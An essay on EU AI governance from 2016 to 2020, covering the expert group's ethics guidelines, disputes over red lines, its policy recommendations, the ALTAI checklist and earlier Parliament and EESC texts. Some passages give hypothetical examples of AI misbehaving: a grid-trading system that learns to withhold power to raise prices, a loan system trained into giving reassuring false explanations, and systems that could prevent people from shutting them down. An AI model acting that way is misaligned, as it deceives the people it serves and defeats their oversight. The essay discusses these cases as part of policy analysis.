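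Pachl thought that seat counts understated some companies' influence. SAP, for example, had an employee in the group and was also represented through DIGITALEUROPE, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Metzinger's preferred figure, four ethicists to 48 others, is a poor measure of industry's influence because the 48 include trade unionists and consumer advocates.

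So companies had enough weight to block a red line, and two members say that they did.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces long extracts from Metzinger's article, in which he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He complained that the group had used rhetoric to cover up hard problems, such as whether people can explain what AI systems do.

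Klöver and Fanta, who were sympathetic to him, found the guidelines "remarkably concrete" compared with earlier voluntary codes. One of their examples was the call to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before developing it. But they agreed that something was missing on explanations. The group wanted people to be able to demand an explanation of decisions that seriously affect their lives, but researchers did not yet know how to provide one for many systems. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at the Vienna University of Technology, told them the work had made it clear that more research was needed.

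The text therefore explains in detail how to build a system but is vague about which systems nobody should build. It is harder to establish that the vagueness was deliberate, because fifty-two people who need consensus in nine months will produce some vague passages without planning to.

The best evidence that work on ethics delayed binding law is the group's timetable. Klöver and Fanta report that in November 2018 the group interrupted its discussion of legislation because it feared that the ethics guidelines would not be ready in time. That discussion was still on hold in April 2019. Work on ethics therefore displaced work on law for about five months, and Klöver and Fanta thought that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws.

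Later events count against the stronger claim that ethics replaced law. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reported that in June 2019 the group recommended a risk-based approach to governance, including a comprehensive mapping of relevant EU laws. The group also proposed some prohibitions. In 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would ban some uses of AI. Csernatoni (2025) calls the resulting AI Act the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI systems, but warns that the EU has since shifted towards deregulation.

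It is impossible to know whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines or been harder for the Commission to write. But companies did not rely on ethics alone to influence it. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes how technology companies met top officials and pressed them directly to keep requirements for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, out of the law.

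A narrower version of the charge is easier to defend. In *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha in the same law journal, Molavi Vasse'i (2019) called the guidelines "a procrastination of effective law enforcement". This complaint is about enforcing existing law, so the later arrival of the AI Act does not answer it. If data protection rules already forbade a facial recognition system, officials could have acted against it in 2019 without waiting for the Act.

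One can judge the process without guessing at anyone's motives. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* lists six minimum conditions for taking an ethics project seriously. The assessments in the right-hand column are this section's own.

| Condition | The expert group |
|---|---|
| Early and regular involvement of outsiders | Partly met, through the online forum and a consultation of about six weeks |
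| Independent outside oversight | Not met, since nobody had the job of checking whether companies followed the guidelines |
| Openness about why decisions were taken | Mostly not met, since the public learned about the fight over red lines largely from the press |
| A stable list of standards with reasons | Mostly met, though ten requirements became seven in four months |
| No replacement of fundamental rights by ethics | Met, since the group started from those rights |
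| A clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law | Largely met, since the draft requires compliance with existing law as well |

The group did badly on oversight and openness. Those failures don't prove ethics washing, but because of them outsiders have to choose between Metzinger's account and Bonefeld-Dahl's.

### Replies and allies

Metzinger's verdict was more generous than his headline. He called the guidelines a compromise of which he was "not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject, and he told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines could be the first draft of a global agreement including China and the United States. They could be both poor and the best available, because by his account neither country had anything comparable. His remark that "trustworthy AI" is "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy, is harder to reconcile with this praise.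 Presumably he valued the legal foundations and the list of principles more than the name.

In her account of the group, Smuha gives the procedural reply that Metzinger signed the guidelines like everyone else and recorded no dissent. This weakens the suggestion that industry forced the text on him, but a member who thinks a document is the best available may sensibly sign it and still criticise it in a newspaper. Smuha also presents the guidelines as one stage in a "continuous journey" towards a governance framework, and so thinks it is a mistake to judge them as final. Floridi similarly defended them by arguing that ethical guidance could shape later legislation. The 2021 proposal supports both views to a fair extent.

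Roberto Viola, director-general of the Commission's DG CONNECT, told reporters that officials had tried to make the guidelines as inclusive as possible. According to Hegemann, he also said that Europe stood for a brand, and that the brand was trust. Such talk from a senior official does little to refute Metzinger's earlier complaint that the Commission was using ethics as decoration for an investment strategy.

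Pachl was his clearest ally from civil society. She called voluntary guidelines "far too little" and wanted the debate to turn to product safety, liability and data protection. She could soon pursue this, because she and Bonefeld-Dahl shared responsibility for drafting the group's policy recommendations. Access Now, a digital rights organisation with a seat in the group, was less critical. Its *Algorithmic accountability* credits the group for basing its ethical principles on human rights, and treats the voluntary status of guidelines as unavoidable.

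A year later, Coeckelbergh joined Metzinger in criticizing the Commission's White Paper of February 2020, which set out plans for possible legislation. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they complained that the Commission had not waited for the group's final results and that members had to read about the White Paper in the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". They also objected that the White Paper left out autonomous weapons and ignored a proposal for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for each major European university.

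They thought the Commission's strongest proposal was to check AI systems before companies could sell them in Europe, but they objected that the checks would apply only to sectors it labelled high-risk. With this proposal the Commission was moving away from ethics and towards binding law, the opposite of what the charge of ethics washing would predict.

### Whether long-term risk fared worse

Artificial consciousness, a long-term risk, started on the same list of red lines as near-term issues such as citizen scoring and facial recognition. By December 2018, all of them had become "critical concerns".

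After that, the long-term concerns fared worse than the near-term ones, which lost their label but kept their explanations. Hegemann found that some of the red lines survived in the final guidelines in a weaker form. Klöver and Fanta report that the long-term section had disappeared, apart from the footnote with its disputed examples. "Disappeared" is a little too strong, because the footnote refers to "such long-term risks", which suggests that the main text still mentioned long-term risks in general.

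The opponents were also different. Klöver and Fanta write that Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, both academics who worked on the ethics of AI, threatened to leave the group if the long-term concerns stayed in. The article doesn't quote either of them, and the only reason it gives is that the section went too far for them, so the report needs some caution. If it is accurate, they had strong leverage, because a group that works by consensus can't easily ignore a threat to leave. Losing Floridi would have been particularly awkward, because his AI4People project had supplied the draft's principles.

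Metzinger's charge therefore explains the loss of the red lines better than the loss of the long-term paragraph. Floridi had received some research money from Google, and Klöver and Fanta mention that he had recently wanted to advise the company on its ethics board, so a determined critic could still suspect industry influence. But Loi and colleagues, who had no wish to help industry, also disliked the paragraph. Companies had more to fear from a ban on facial recognition, a product they could already sell, than from a few sentences about AGI. If commercial pressure had been the main cause in both cases, the near-term concerns should have been weakened more than the long-term ones.

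Metzinger conceded that the long-term scenarios were very unlikely, and argued only that the group should not ignore them. This position was difficult to defend in a negotiation because he was asking colleagues to spend time on something he did not expect to happen, while members who cared about citizen scoring could point to China.

Metzinger wrote in April 2019 that, realistically, only the next Commission could now draw convincing red lines. Two years later, that Commission proposed a law that would ban several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring. The proposal did not ban research on artificial consciousness. It also left out military AI, so not every near-term concern did better than the long-term ones.

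## Risk in the policy recommendations and the assessment list

The High-Level Expert Group on AI returned to prohibitions in its *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published on 26 June 2019, less than three months after the guidelines. The group had written the guidelines for people who build or use AI, but it addressed the 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments. Governments can ban things, spend public money and negotiate with each other, so the new document was a better place to deal with risks that no single company could manage.

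### What the group wanted governments to do

The group sorted its recommendations into eight areas. The first four are parts of society where it hoped AI would do good, and the other four are things it thought Europe would need to make that happen. The examples below come from a law firm's summary, Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* (2019), and a list of highlights, *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, by ALLAI, an organisation that Virginia Dignum co-founded.

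| Area | Example |
|---|---|
| A. Humans and society | Governments refrain from mass surveillance |
| B. Private sector | Small companies get technical help to adopt AI |
| C. Public sector | Contractors hand back data of general public interest for others to reuse |
| D. Research and academia | Governments increase and simplify research funding |
| E. Data and infrastructure | People can donate their data for specific purposes |
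| F. Skills and education | Children practise critical thinking, judgement and empathy |
| G. Governance and regulation | The EU reviews all its laws that are particularly relevant to AI |
| H. Funding and investment | Europe invests significantly more |

ALLAI counts more than 100 recommendations, presumably because many of the 33 contain several proposals. Only area G is mainly about rules, and most of the others are about helping Europe build and use more AI.

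Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member of the group, objected to this emphasis. It argued in *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions* that the overriding aim was to get as much AI as possible into use, as soon as possible, at the expense of precautions. Hidvegi wanted clear safeguards, red lines and enforcement instead. The table partly supports her. But Smuha explains that the Commission had asked the group for advice on competitiveness as well as regulation, so some of the emphasis came from the task it was given.

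### Firmer words about near-term harms

The group was firmer in June 2019 about most of the near-term concerns than it had been in its draft guidelines.

| Practice | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | Recommendations, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people | Objected to large-scale scoring by authorities, but left room for exceptions | Ban mass-scale scoring with AI |
| Identifying people | Use AI proportionately, and do not assume consent | Refrain from unjustified biometric tracking, identification and profiling |
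| Covert systems | Tell people they are dealing with a machine, or let them ask | Require systems to disclose that they are not human |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Supported a European Parliament resolution | Monitor and restrict their development, including cyber weapons |

Weapons are the exception. The Parliament's resolution had called for negotiations on a binding ban, whereas a government could "monitor and restrict" such weapons and still develop some of them.

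The term "red lines" also came back. According to a news item reprinted by Eurosmart, a digital security trade association, the group wanted to define red lines and to discuss possible bans on high-risk applications "with affected stakeholders". This is much weaker than setting red lines, because it leaves the decision to a later discussion. That may be why industry members accepted the term in June after resisting it in the guidelines. A red line in the guidelines would have put immediate pressure on their products, whereas a discussion gave them another chance to argue.

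In *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, the trade association techUK thought many of the recommendations were sensible but perhaps so broad that people would interpret them differently. The advice to refrain from "disproportionate" surveillance has this problem, because few governments would call their own surveillance disproportionate.

The group's strongest warning was also about surveillance. It wrote that a pervasive AI surveillance system would be "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels", as quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019). The group was thinking of governments that want to "secure society", but limits on mass surveillance would also reduce the existential risk of a permanent worldwide dictatorship.

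The group also advised governments not to give AI systems legal personality, the status that lets a company own property or appear in court. This is sensible for existing products, because a manufacturer could otherwise try to blame its robot for an accident. The recommendation would also deny that status to conscious machines, including Metzinger's suffering machines, but lawmakers could protect them without making them legal persons, as they already do for animals.

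### Degrees of risk, and precaution

The group rejected a single set of rules for all AI. According to Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group publishes AI policy and investment recommendations*, it wanted a "tailored approach" that accounts for different needs and sensitivities. ALLAI describes two principles for new regulation: a risk-based approach in general, and the precautionary principle for "specifically risky" AI.

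Under a risk-based approach, rules get stricter as the likelihood and severity of harm increase. A program that sorts holiday photos might mislabel one in 20, but the harm is too minor to justify a law. An automatic braking system might fail only once in ten million journeys, but a failure could kill people, so strict testing is justified. The approach works well when regulators can estimate both likelihood and severity at least roughly.

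The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, defines the precautionary principle as the view that scientific uncertainty about a new technology justifies caution, especially when the damage could be serious or irreversible (AEI 2024). A regulator who follows it can act before anyone has proved that the harm will happen.

Inside Privacy reports that the group asked policymakers to consider a mandatory trustworthiness assessment for systems that could significantly affect human lives. That would have turned the voluntary checklist into a legal duty. A precautionary approach could go further and stop a system before anyone knew how likely it was to do harm.

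AGI fits this second principle well, because the group had suggested in its draft guidelines that nobody could compute AGI's probability. Under the principle, which the group adopted in June 2019, a government could have required a developer of self-improving AI to stop for an outside inspection without first determining how likely a disaster was.

Neither ALLAI's 15 highlights nor Inside Privacy's longer summary mentions AGI or other long-term risks from advanced AI. ALLAI mentions monitoring only in connection with weapons, Inside Privacy not at all, and neither lists AI safety research as a funding priority. Summaries can leave out brief points, and Dignum, one of ALLAI's founders, had reportedly threatened to leave the expert group over the long-term section of the guidelines, which may have affected ALLAI's selection. The two summaries are therefore good evidence that long-term risk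 was not a main theme of the recommendations, but they do not rule out a passing mention.

### Veale's critique

Academics as well as campaigners criticised the recommendations. Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, found significant deficits in them. *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (Veale, 2020) concentrates on how the group framed the issues, whose expertise it represented, and its failure to acknowledge the power and infrastructure behind the modern information economy.

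Infrastructure matters when, for example, a hospital rents an AI system from a large cloud company. The hospital can follow every guideline, but the cloud company decides when to change the system, what to charge for it and whether to withdraw it. Rules that apply only to the hospital would not cover the organisation with the most control.

The strongest reply to Veale's criticism is that the group did address power in places. ALLAI's list includes countering commercial surveillance and having competition authorities consider data advantages when they assess market power. These measures deal with companies that hold a lot of data, but they would do less about a company that controls the computers and software everyone else depends on, so the reply answers only part of the criticism.

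Access Now, a member of the group, supported Veale on representation and wanted the new Commission to work with "a much more diverse set of stakeholders and underrepresented voices". Breton later argued that the group needed many companies to cover different sectors. That justifies a large number of industry seats, but not a shortage of other members.

Veale does not list long-term risk among his subjects, but his attention to infrastructure would still have been useful for addressing it. A regulator that watched the largest computing centres could find out about a powerful general system while a company was still building it. If the regulator looked only at applications, it would not find out until somebody put the system to use.

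### Turning principles into questions

The expert group's next task was to revise the checklist at the end of the guidelines. It had written the checklist to turn its principles into steps a developer could take. Smuha writes that without such steps, adherence to voluntary guidelines could become "an empty PR-exercise".

The revised version of the assessment list is the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). By then Charlotte Stix held Smuha's former job as the group's coordinator. According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), more than 350 stakeholders took part in the pilot, and the feedback included 50 in-depth interviews with selected companies.

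The assessment list has a set of questions for each of the seven requirements. The group advised organisations to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before starting on these questions. Its sample questions for that first step cover discrimination, children, personal data, and freedom of expression and assembly. They don't cover the right to life, which a catastrophe would most obviously violate, though the group offered them only as examples.

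Suppose a company sells a system that runs a large battery on the electricity grid. The system buys power when it is cheap, sells it when it is expensive, and keeps learning from prices while in use. Its objective is profit. The table gives five of the group's questions in shortened form, with answers the company might reach if it took them seriously.

| What the group asked | What the company might find |
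|---|---|
| Did you take specific oversight measures because the system is self-learning or autonomous? | An engineer should approve every trade above a certain size |
| Is there a "stop button", or a procedure to abort safely? | Cutting off the battery suddenly could cause a blackout, so a simpler program has to take over first |
| Did you consider the system learning "novel or unusual methods" to score well on its objective? | It could learn to hold back power during a shortage, because that raises the price |
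| Did you assess the risk of malicious use or misuse? | A hacker, or a greedy manager, could create a shortage deliberately |
| Can you tell when the system has changed enough to need a new safety review? | After six months of learning, its trades may look nothing like the ones the company tested |

Answering these questions would probably help the company build a safer product. The group also asked whether developers had red-teamed the system, and it wrote that whistleblowers should be protected. Avin and Belfield had recommended both measures in their response to the draft guidelines.

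The third question is about alignment, although the group did not use the word. The battery system would be doing what the company told it, but in a way nobody there wanted. In the draft guidelines, the group had discussed alignment only in a footnote about self-improving AGI. By 2020 it was asking the makers of ordinary products about the same problem, which is progress.

The group put this question under the heading of continual learning, so it applies only to systems that keep learning in use. The company could train its system on ten years of past prices, switch off the learning before selling the system, and skip the question by truthfully answering that the system does not learn continually. But the system might already have learned during training to hold back power, and it would keep doing so in use.

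The questions are also easy to answer carelessly. An organisation could answer yes to "Did you consider" after a six-month study or a five-minute discussion. The group allowed organisations to use whichever parts of the list they saw fit, and did not guarantee that a system would meet the requirements. Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI* explains that the online version shows organisations how well they follow the requirements, based on their own answers, and gives some recommendations. This is reasonable for a company that wants to improve, but it does not constrain other companies. Like the earlier checklist, the list has no question about whether a system could prevent people from stopping it.

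### What the list leaves to the reader

None of the questions in the assessment list mentions AGI, superintelligence or human extinction. The phrase "longer term" appears in the accompanying text, but it refers to keeping stakeholders involved after a system is in use. The many questions about monitoring concern companies checking their own systems, not governments tracking the progress of AI.

Some of the group's wording is broad enough to cover a catastrophe. The group asked whether faults or misuse could have damaging effects on "human or societal safety", and wrote that AI must not pose "a systemic threat to society at large". An engineer worried about a system escaping human control could cite either phrase. But the group's examples of harm to society were fake news, a divided electorate and totalitarian behaviour, which would lead an engineer who relied on them to think about elections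 rather than loss of control.

In the passage most relevant to Metzinger, which comes before the questions on societal and environmental well-being, the group wrote that people should treat "other sentient beings" as stakeholders throughout an AI system's life. A sentient being is one that can feel, so read literally, this would include a conscious machine, though the group probably meant animals. The questions that follow cover energy use, jobs and democracy, but not whether a system might be able to suffer. Nobody would have known how to test for suffering, but a developer could at least have said whether it was trying to build a conscious machine.

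The group could have reduced these omissions by adding a question for companies that develop systems able to build their own successors. The list already had questions that apply only to some systems, such as those about continual learning, so other companies could have skipped this one too. One can defend leaving out a question about extinction for every company, because a practical list needs questions that its users can answer. A maker of accounting software would have dismissed such a question, and might have taken the one about data protection less seriously.

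A week after the assessment list, the group published its sectoral report on applying the recommendations in the public sector, in healthcare, and in manufacturing and the internet of things. According to DIGITALEUROPE, participants in the workshops for the report thought that existing law and the lessons of the guidelines together provided a good framework. That may be true of hospitals and factories, which already have to follow detailed safety rules. The participants' view is weaker evidence about AI in general, because the workshops dealt with particular sectors.

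### A general system has no single grade

Both the recommendations and the assessment list depend on knowing what a system is for. In the list, the group asked developers to define risk levels "in each specific use case". This approach was natural in 2019 and 2020, when most products did one job, but it is a problem for systems that can do hundreds.

Imagine a regulator with three grades. A chatbot that recommends shoes is low risk, software that selects job applicants is high risk, and a system that scores citizens is illegal. A company then builds a general system that could do any of these things. The regulator has three ways to grade it:

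- **By intended purpose.** The company has no particular purpose in mind, so the system gets the lowest grade or none at all.
- **By the worst thing it could do.** Since it could score citizens, it would be illegal, even for a customer who only wants help with emails.
- **By each use separately.** The shoe shop gets light rules and the employer gets strict ones.

The third way is the best of these. AEI, one of its defenders, argues that case-based rules for specific applications are likely to manage the risks of models like ChatGPT better than overarching rules would. An employer knows far more about how it chooses staff than the model's developer does, so it makes sense for the employer to answer for discrimination.

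The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, notes in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) how hard it is to evaluate every possible use of general-purpose AI. If a company has 1,000 customers with five uses each, and every assessment takes two days, assessing them all would take 10,000 working days, or about 45 years for one person. Customers could also add new uses at any time.

Separate assessments also miss faults that all the uses share. Suppose an update contains an error that would cost €20,000 in each of the 5,000 uses. Each assessor might honestly judge that the customer could bear that loss, so all 5,000 assessments would rate the risk as low. If the error struck every use on the same day, the total loss would be €100 million, which no single assessment would include.

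Most importantly, a scheme that grades uses does not cover systems still in the laboratory. The draft guidelines' advice on oversight has the same gap. AEI's argument does not help here, because a system in the laboratory has no application to regulate.

Under the expert group's own recommendations, governments could have avoided this problem by calling self-improving AI "specifically risky" and applying the precautionary principle to its development. They would have had to judge the system by what it could do, before anyone chose an application for it.

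That kind of judgement is hard to combine with a risk-based approach. The EU later created a separate category for general-purpose models in the AI Act. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) supports risk-based regulation but calls this category "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". His objection is reasonable if risk comes from particular uses, but it is less convincing for a system that could do serious harm before anyone has put it to use.

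## Long-term AI risk in other EU texts, from 2016 to the AI Act

When the expert group first met in June 2018, other EU bodies had already written about AI that might outgrow human control. The European Parliament had gone furthest. In 2016 its legal affairs committee considered a sentence about the survival of humanity, but cut most of it before the full Parliament voted.

### The survival of the species

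Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, warned in her draft report *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (31 May 2016) that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If nobody prepared for this, she wrote, it could challenge humanity's capacity to control its own creation, and perhaps also its capacity to "ensure the survival of the species". This is existential risk in nearly the strict sense. Her timescale was also much shorter than that of the expert group, which two years later placed its examples in "the very distant future".

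The sentence was a recital, one of the opening clauses that give the reasons for a parliamentary resolution. In the numbered paragraphs that follow, members ask the Commission or national governments to act. Delvaux's paragraph on research did not match her recital. She asked for programmes with "short-term verification" of their results, to find out what real risks came with spreading the technology. Engineers can assess a delivery drone this way after flying it for a year, but not a machine that might be decades away.

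She also proposed a European agency for robotics and AI that would report to the Parliament every year. Its staff could have watched for early signs of the machines described in her recital, but she assigned them to monitor "robotics-based applications", and her definition of a smart robot required some kind of physical body or support. They would probably have spent their time on cars, drones and care robots.

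Delvaux's only rule against harming humanity as a whole was in a footnote. It came from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, to which he later added that a robot may not harm humanity. She noted that nobody can convert these laws into machine code, so designers, producers and operators would have to follow them instead. Even an engineer who agreed with the rule might not know which projects it forbade.

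By 26 October 2016, committee members had proposed five changes to the recital, which the European Parliament published without reasons:

| Proposed by | Change to the recital |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas, Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete it |
| Axel Voss | Keep the possibility that AI surpasses human intellect, and delete everything about control and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Replace "if not prepared for" with "if not closely monitored", and place the challenge "at some future point" |
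| Notis Marias | AI might surpass human intellect only "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective", and keep the rest |

Delvaux may have hoped that a vaguer date would keep the rest of her sentence in the text. Marias proposed a mild change and also wanted a new recital mentioning the physicist Stephen Hawking's objections to AI. Three of the seven members wanted to delete the whole subject, and a fourth wanted to delete the mention of danger.

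The committee's compromise, which combined Delvaux's new date with Voss's deletion, appears in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), dated 27 January. The recital kept only the possibility that AI might "surpass human intellectual capacity" in the long term. It no longer mentioned any consequence, so readers could take the prediction as good or bad news.

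The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* (2017), a short summary of the procedure, gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. Members removed a long recital in which the committee had suggested examining a tax on robots' work, but they left the committee's sentence about surpassing human intellect unchanged. It was therefore the committee that decided to drop the reference to survival.

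The numbered paragraphs, by contrast, gained a reference to long-term risk. In the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), members called on the Commission and governments to "stimulate research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities" of robotics and AI, a request missing from Delvaux's draft. They also wanted products to be evaluated for safety under the precautionary principle before reaching the market, and they considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times".

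The Parliament's text thus lost its reason for worrying about advanced AI and gained a request to study it. The request is useful but weaker without the reason, because a research official could meet it with a study of unemployment in 2040. The demand for control is similarly open to a narrower reading. It appears in a paragraph about robots complementing people and about children or elderly people becoming attached to them, so the members who voted for it may have been thinking of robots in care homes.

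The members also added several warnings against slowing innovation. Delvaux had recommended a "gradualist, pragmatic cautious approach". The adopted text keeps the phrase and adds that the aim is to ensure "that we do not stifle innovation". Another recital states that rules must not affect the process of research and development in robotics. Taken literally, that would rule out any limit on laboratories, including the ban Metzinger proposed on work towards conscious machines.

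### A debate that overshadows today's AI

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other civil society groups, adopted an opinion on AI in May 2017 by 159 votes to 3, with 14 abstentions. *Sztuczna inteligencja* (2017), the Polish edition of the opinion, lists superintelligence, a word the Parliament had avoided, as the last of 11 areas in which AI raises concerns for society. The others include ethics, safety, privacy, work, democracy and warfare.

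The Committee accepted that the discussion about superintelligence was important, but its main point was that this discussion overshadowed the debate about the AI already in use. It wanted a balanced debate based on facts, without doom-mongering or playing everything down.

The Committee's complaint is about attention, and it can be right even if superintelligence is dangerous. A parliament that spent nine hours on rogue machines and one on biased hiring software would be neglecting people whom the software was already harming. But the EU institutions weren't doing this, and the complaint fits newspapers and conferences better. Three months before the complaint, the Parliament had adopted dozens of recitals and paragraphs about liability, jobs, privacy and drones, with one short sentence about machines surpassing human intellect.

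Besides making this complaint, the Committee wanted to recognise, name and follow breakthroughs in AI so that society could deal with them properly and in time. This aim is more specific than the expert group's later wording about keeping long-term concerns under consideration, because it identifies who would monitor breakthroughs. But it does not define a breakthrough or specify who would act on one.

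Its best-known proposal was a "human-in-command" approach. The rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained it in the EESC press release *Artificial Intelligence* as a world in which "machines remain machines and people retain control over these machines at all times". She meant that people should keep technical control of AI and also decide whether, when and how to use it, and which jobs, care or medical decisions to hand over to it.

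Muller's "human-in-command" principle covers two different problems. One is who decides. If a hospital's managers let software choose which patients to treat first and the nurses object, the managers could reverse the decision that afternoon. The other problem arises with a system that could prevent people from switching it off, because everyone at the hospital might agree to shut it down and still be unable to. The principle states the goal in this second case but gives no method for achieving it.

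The Committee also rejected legal personality for robots, an idea that Delvaux had raised. It argued that legal personality would weaken liability law, which makes companies careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. If a robot were liable for its own debts, a manufacturer could assign it the risky work and keep the profits. The expert group also advised governments against the idea in 2019.

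Muller also became a member of the expert group. According to EU Reporter, she welcomed the Commission's announcement of the group in March 2018 because it fully took up the requests in the 2017 opinion, beginning with a European ethical code. The group was thus already expected to produce an ethical code for present systems three months before it met.

The EESC kept its practical emphasis after the guidelines came out. In *Human-centric artificial intelligence* (2019), an opinion on the Commission's April 2019 communication, it asked for certification of AI products and for workers to be trained to stop machines in an emergency. These measures suit a factory, where a worker can see the robot arm and reach the switch.

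### Four authors and one dismissal

In March 2018, three months before the expert group's first meeting, the Parliament's panel for assessing science and technology published the report *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* It grew out of a seminar in Brussels in October 2017. Metzinger, Häggström, Miles Brundage (then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford) and the computer scientist Peter Bentley each wrote a chapter, and they disagreed sharply.

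Häggström described all four chapters on his blog that week. He had written one of them and called Bentley's "abysmally bad", so he was not neutral. But he set out Bentley's arguments one by one, so readers can judge most of them.

Brundage's position was "conditional optimism". He argued that an AI breakthrough could have an extremely good outcome if humanity avoided extinction and other permanent disasters, but he did not predict that it would go well. This makes safety more important, since a disaster would deprive people of that future as well as what they already have.

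Bentley thought that superintelligence was not going to happen, and told the seminar that it was "entirely irrational to even conceive that it will emerge". His arguments, with Häggström's answers, were roughly these:

| Bentley's argument | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineers who build AI understand it best | Building AI is a different skill from predicting its future, and leading AI researchers disagree with each other |
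| The "no free lunch" theorem shows that no method is good at everything | The theorem applies to a world without any structure, and the real world has plenty |
| More computing power will not create superintelligence by itself | No serious thinker claims that it will |
| There is no evidence that a superintelligence would wish to harm people | Bentley knew the theory of instrumental goals and did not answer it |
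| Nobody could test an advanced system fully, so progress will be slow | All engineers rely on partial testing |

Bentley was partly right about expertise. People who build AI know what currently fails and why, which helps them predict the next few years. It helps much less with predicting 2060, just as a farmer who understands soil may have no idea what people will eat in forty years. The argument also can't settle a dispute among AI researchers, since both sides have the same expertise.

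According to the no free lunch theorem, no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, including completely random ones. If a telephone book listed names in random order, nobody could do better than reading until the right one turned up. Real telephone books are alphabetical, so a good method finds a name in seconds. Intelligence depends on finding such order, and the theorem sets no limit on how well a machine could do this in a world that has order.

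Bentley's argument about testing deserves more attention than Häggström gave it, because it supports the opposite of what Bentley concluded. Bentley imagined a system with 100 inputs that can each take 10 values, which gives 10<sup>100</sup> possible cases. Checking them all at a billion cases a second would take vastly longer than the age of the universe. He concluded that the need for testing would hold back advanced AI. But it would hold back only a company that waits for the tests. A company afraid of losing a race could release the system after testing a tiny fraction of the cases, and nobody would know how it behaves in the rest.

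Bentley also wrote that people are terrible at predicting the future and that almost all predictions turn out to be completely wrong. Häggström pointed out that this did not make Bentley any less certain about his own predictions. If predictions about AI are mostly worthless, it makes sense to prepare for several outcomes, which is close to what the expert group argued in its draft guidelines.

In his chapter, Metzinger argued that the EU should set aside separate resources for "unknown unknowns", AI risks that people discover only by accident and late. The expert group later used the same phrase in its draft when it called for investment in reducing uncertainty. Metzinger may have introduced it to the group, although the expression was already common.

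Metzinger also warned that a technology able to make its actions easier for people to understand could in principle learn to deceive them. This bears on the expert group's call for explanations, which falls under transparency, one of its seven requirements. For example, a bank might train a loan system to explain its decisions and score it by how few customers complain. If the true explanation were that the system marks down applicants from poor districts, a reassuring false one would draw fewer complaints, so the training would favour it. The guidelines are still right to call for explanations, but someone has to check them against what the system does.

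Each author signed a separate chapter of the report, so Metzinger could propose a ban on research into conscious machines without Bentley's agreement, and the Parliament could publish the proposal without adopting it. In the expert group, Metzinger had to find wording that 51 other people would accept.

### The ethics advisers

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, a body of 15 independent advisers to the Commission, published its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* on 9 March 2018, the day the Commission opened applications for the expert group. The advisers proposed nine principles drawn from the EU Treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the same sources the expert group later used for its own. They also called for a process leading to a common ethical and legal framework. Floridi and colleagues used the statement as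 one of the six sources for AI4People, so it also reached the expert group through their work.

The advisers called the Asilomar AI Principles one of the leading initiatives in the field. They also mentioned that Google Brain was developing AI "that allegedly builds AI better and faster than humans can", and that AlphaZero had taught itself chess to world-champion level in four hours. They used the Google Brain and AlphaZero examples to show that people can no longer follow how such systems reach their results. They did not discuss what might happen if AI kept building better AI, and their statement does not mention AGI, superintelligence or extinction.

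Their view of autonomy helps explain this. They argued that autonomy, in philosophy, is the capacity to set one's own rules and goals, and that only human beings have it. They therefore thought it wrong to call any machine "autonomous", however sophisticated, and kept the word in quotation marks. They focused instead on which human being was responsible for what the machine did.

This is a strong argument against companies that blame their software, but it doesn't show that people will stay in control. People cannot stop an avalanche, even though it has no goals or dignity. A system with badly chosen objectives could be just as hard to stop without being autonomous in the philosophers' sense. The advisers wrote that decisions about values "cannot be left to machines, no matter how powerful they are". That is a claim about what people ought to do, and it would not help them if a powerful machine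 were already beyond their control.

Parts of the statement could support work on catastrophic risk. The advisers wanted "meaningful human control", a principle that began in the debate about weapons. They called for a precautionary approach, though the danger they meant was misuse. Under sustainability, they wrote of a duty to preserve the conditions for life on Earth and the "continued prospering for mankind", but gave priority to protecting the environment. They also complained that current discussions lacked an overview of the technologies likely to appear in the next decade.

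Compared with the Parliament's resolution and this statement, the expert group's draft of December 2018 was unusually open about advanced AI. The group's final guidelines were much closer to typical EU texts of the period.

### From the White Paper to the first proposal

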